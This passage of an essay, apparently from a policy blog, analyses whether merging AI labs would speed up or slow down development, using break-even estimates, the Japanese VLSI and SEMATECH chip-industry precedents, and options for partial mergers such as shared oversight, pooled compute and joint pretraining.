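Others expected it to speed up development. One commenter argued that a monopoly could charge more for its models and pay its researchers less, leaving more money for development. The argument is reasonable for a single Western project, but not for a merger of two labs that still had competitors. Such a merger would also destroy less competition, and the merged lab could keep comparing its methods with outside results.

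### A merger meant to slow things down

People who want a merger for safety might accept the lost progress or even welcome it. The Information describes the merger on Altman's list as one of three proposals for developing AI safely, so speed is not its main purpose. In its plan for an international project, Forethought wants a temporary monopoly partly so that developers can slow down at critical moments, and suggests that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. But the project would first speed up development by paying for larger training runs, to build a big enough lead to slow down later.

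A merged lab would build such a lead slowly. After breaking even, it would need another L ÷ g months to get L months ahead of where the labs would have been. A six-month lead would take until month 60 with g at 0.2, or until about month 31 with g at 0.5.

A slowdown caused by a badly run merger is also different from a planned pause, in which a lab could stop training larger models and move its staff and chips to safety research. The merger would slow safety research too, and might distract the people who watch for dangerous behaviour. In the online discussion, Forethought's side objected to bureaucracy that reduces competence indiscriminately, while another commenter considered slower progress an argument for centralisation.

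One real advantage of a single project is that it could stop to investigate a warning sign without a rival overtaking it. Merging only two labs would not provide this, because other developers would carry on. Labs might also agree on a speed limit without merging. Huxiu notes that Anthropic has promised a policy framework on the speed of AI research by 15 January 2027.

### What rival chip makers shared

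From 1976 to 1980, Japan's VLSI project brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba to work on very-large-scale integration, which meant fitting far more components on a chip. The government paid about 40% of the cost. Around 100 researchers from the companies and a government institute worked in a joint laboratory on problems all five companies shared, such as drawing circuit patterns with electron beams and improving silicon crystals.

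The companies kept much of the work in their own laboratories, especially the development of chips they planned to sell, so they could learn from the joint research and still compete. They did very well in the 1980s, but they had also invested heavily on their own, so it is hard to tell how much the project contributed.

Fourteen American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH in 1987 to catch up with Japan. The US government contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget. The members first intended to develop manufacturing processes together, but they were reluctant to share their best methods. SEMATECH instead began to work mainly with its members' suppliers, paying them to develop better equipment, testing their machines and setting common standards.

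The new approach had problems too. Some members wanted research they could use directly, and three left in the early 1990s. SEMATECH also supported GCA, an American maker of machines that print circuits on silicon, but could not make its members buy GCA's machines. GCA closed in 1993. A shared tool for AI labs could fail in the same way if researchers kept using their existing tools.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, compared members' research spending with that of other American chip makers before and after SEMATECH began. They estimated that SEMATECH reduced members' spending by about $300 million a year, or roughly 9%, and took this as a sign that the companies were sharing results instead of repeating each other's work. If the members learned as much as before with 9% less money, each dollar bought about 10% more research. But the study didn't measure research results,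 and many non-members were younger companies whose budgets might have changed differently anyway.

### How much would a partial merger achieve?

These precedents suggest that rivals cooperate most easily on things they all need and none of them sells. For AI labs, these could include safety tests, formats for tasks and checkpoints, and tools for running the same code on different chips. Labs could also jointly ask chip makers for features they all want, although Google would be both a supplier and a competitor.

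The next table applies the break-even formula to the four depths of merger. For shared research, g is 0.1, in line with the most favourable reading of the SEMATECH result. The other figures are guesses.

| Depth of merger | Months of integration | Loss | Gain afterwards | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common oversight | 3 | Very small | None intended | Does not apply |
| Pooled compute | 4 | 5% | 10% | 6 months |
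| Shared research | 6 | 10% | 10% | 12 months |
| Single model programme | 12 | 30% | 20% to 50% | 19 to 30 months |

Shared oversight needs the least integration. METR's study of Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine a lab closely while it keeps working. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence behind them, so a shared oversight body would need to let its members' governments or other trusted reviewers check that evidence. One commenter in the Forethought discussion suggested that each lab could develop models in its own way but report to a central body in a standard format.

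Pooling compute can produce gains quickly if the labs mainly exchange chips for inference and smaller jobs. The 10% gain would disappear if suppliers refused to let one lab use the other's capacity, or if the code ran on only one type of chip. The labs could test both conditions with a few thousand chips before committing the rest.

Shared research is the closest to what the chip makers did, but AI labs may find it harder to separate shared knowledge from trade secrets. Every chip maker could use a better way to draw circuits with an electron beam, but each still needed its own designs to make a good product. In AI, a better training method might be most of what makes one lab's model superior. SEMATECH's members would not share secrets of that kind, so two AI labs might share their methods freely only if both had a stake in the resulting profits.

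Another partial merger would combine only the start of a model's development. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a project that would do only pretraining and safety testing, then share models close to the frontier with several companies. Those companies would fine-tune the models, sell access and keep competing for customers, so the labs would not have to combine their products or sales teams. But researchers would still have to agree on one architecture, tokenizer, training stack and set of chips, which is the hardest part of a full merger. The project would also have to decide where pretraining ends, now that labs put so much computing power into reinforcement learning.

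Another commenter described a looser plan, which they attributed to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in which a coalition develops several models at the same pace and each member trains on its own cluster. The members would need common tests and a shared schedule, but not a common codebase. They could slow down together and still have several independent models to compare. The plan would do little to make any one training run larger.

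On the table's figures, a full merger would overtake shared research only after 48 months if it raised progress by 20%, or after 21 months if it raised progress by 50%. Two labs unsure which gain was more realistic could start with shared research and see how often one side's ideas improved the other's models. If they later merged fully, they would have lost some time, but they would already have done the security work, the common tests and many of the experiments.
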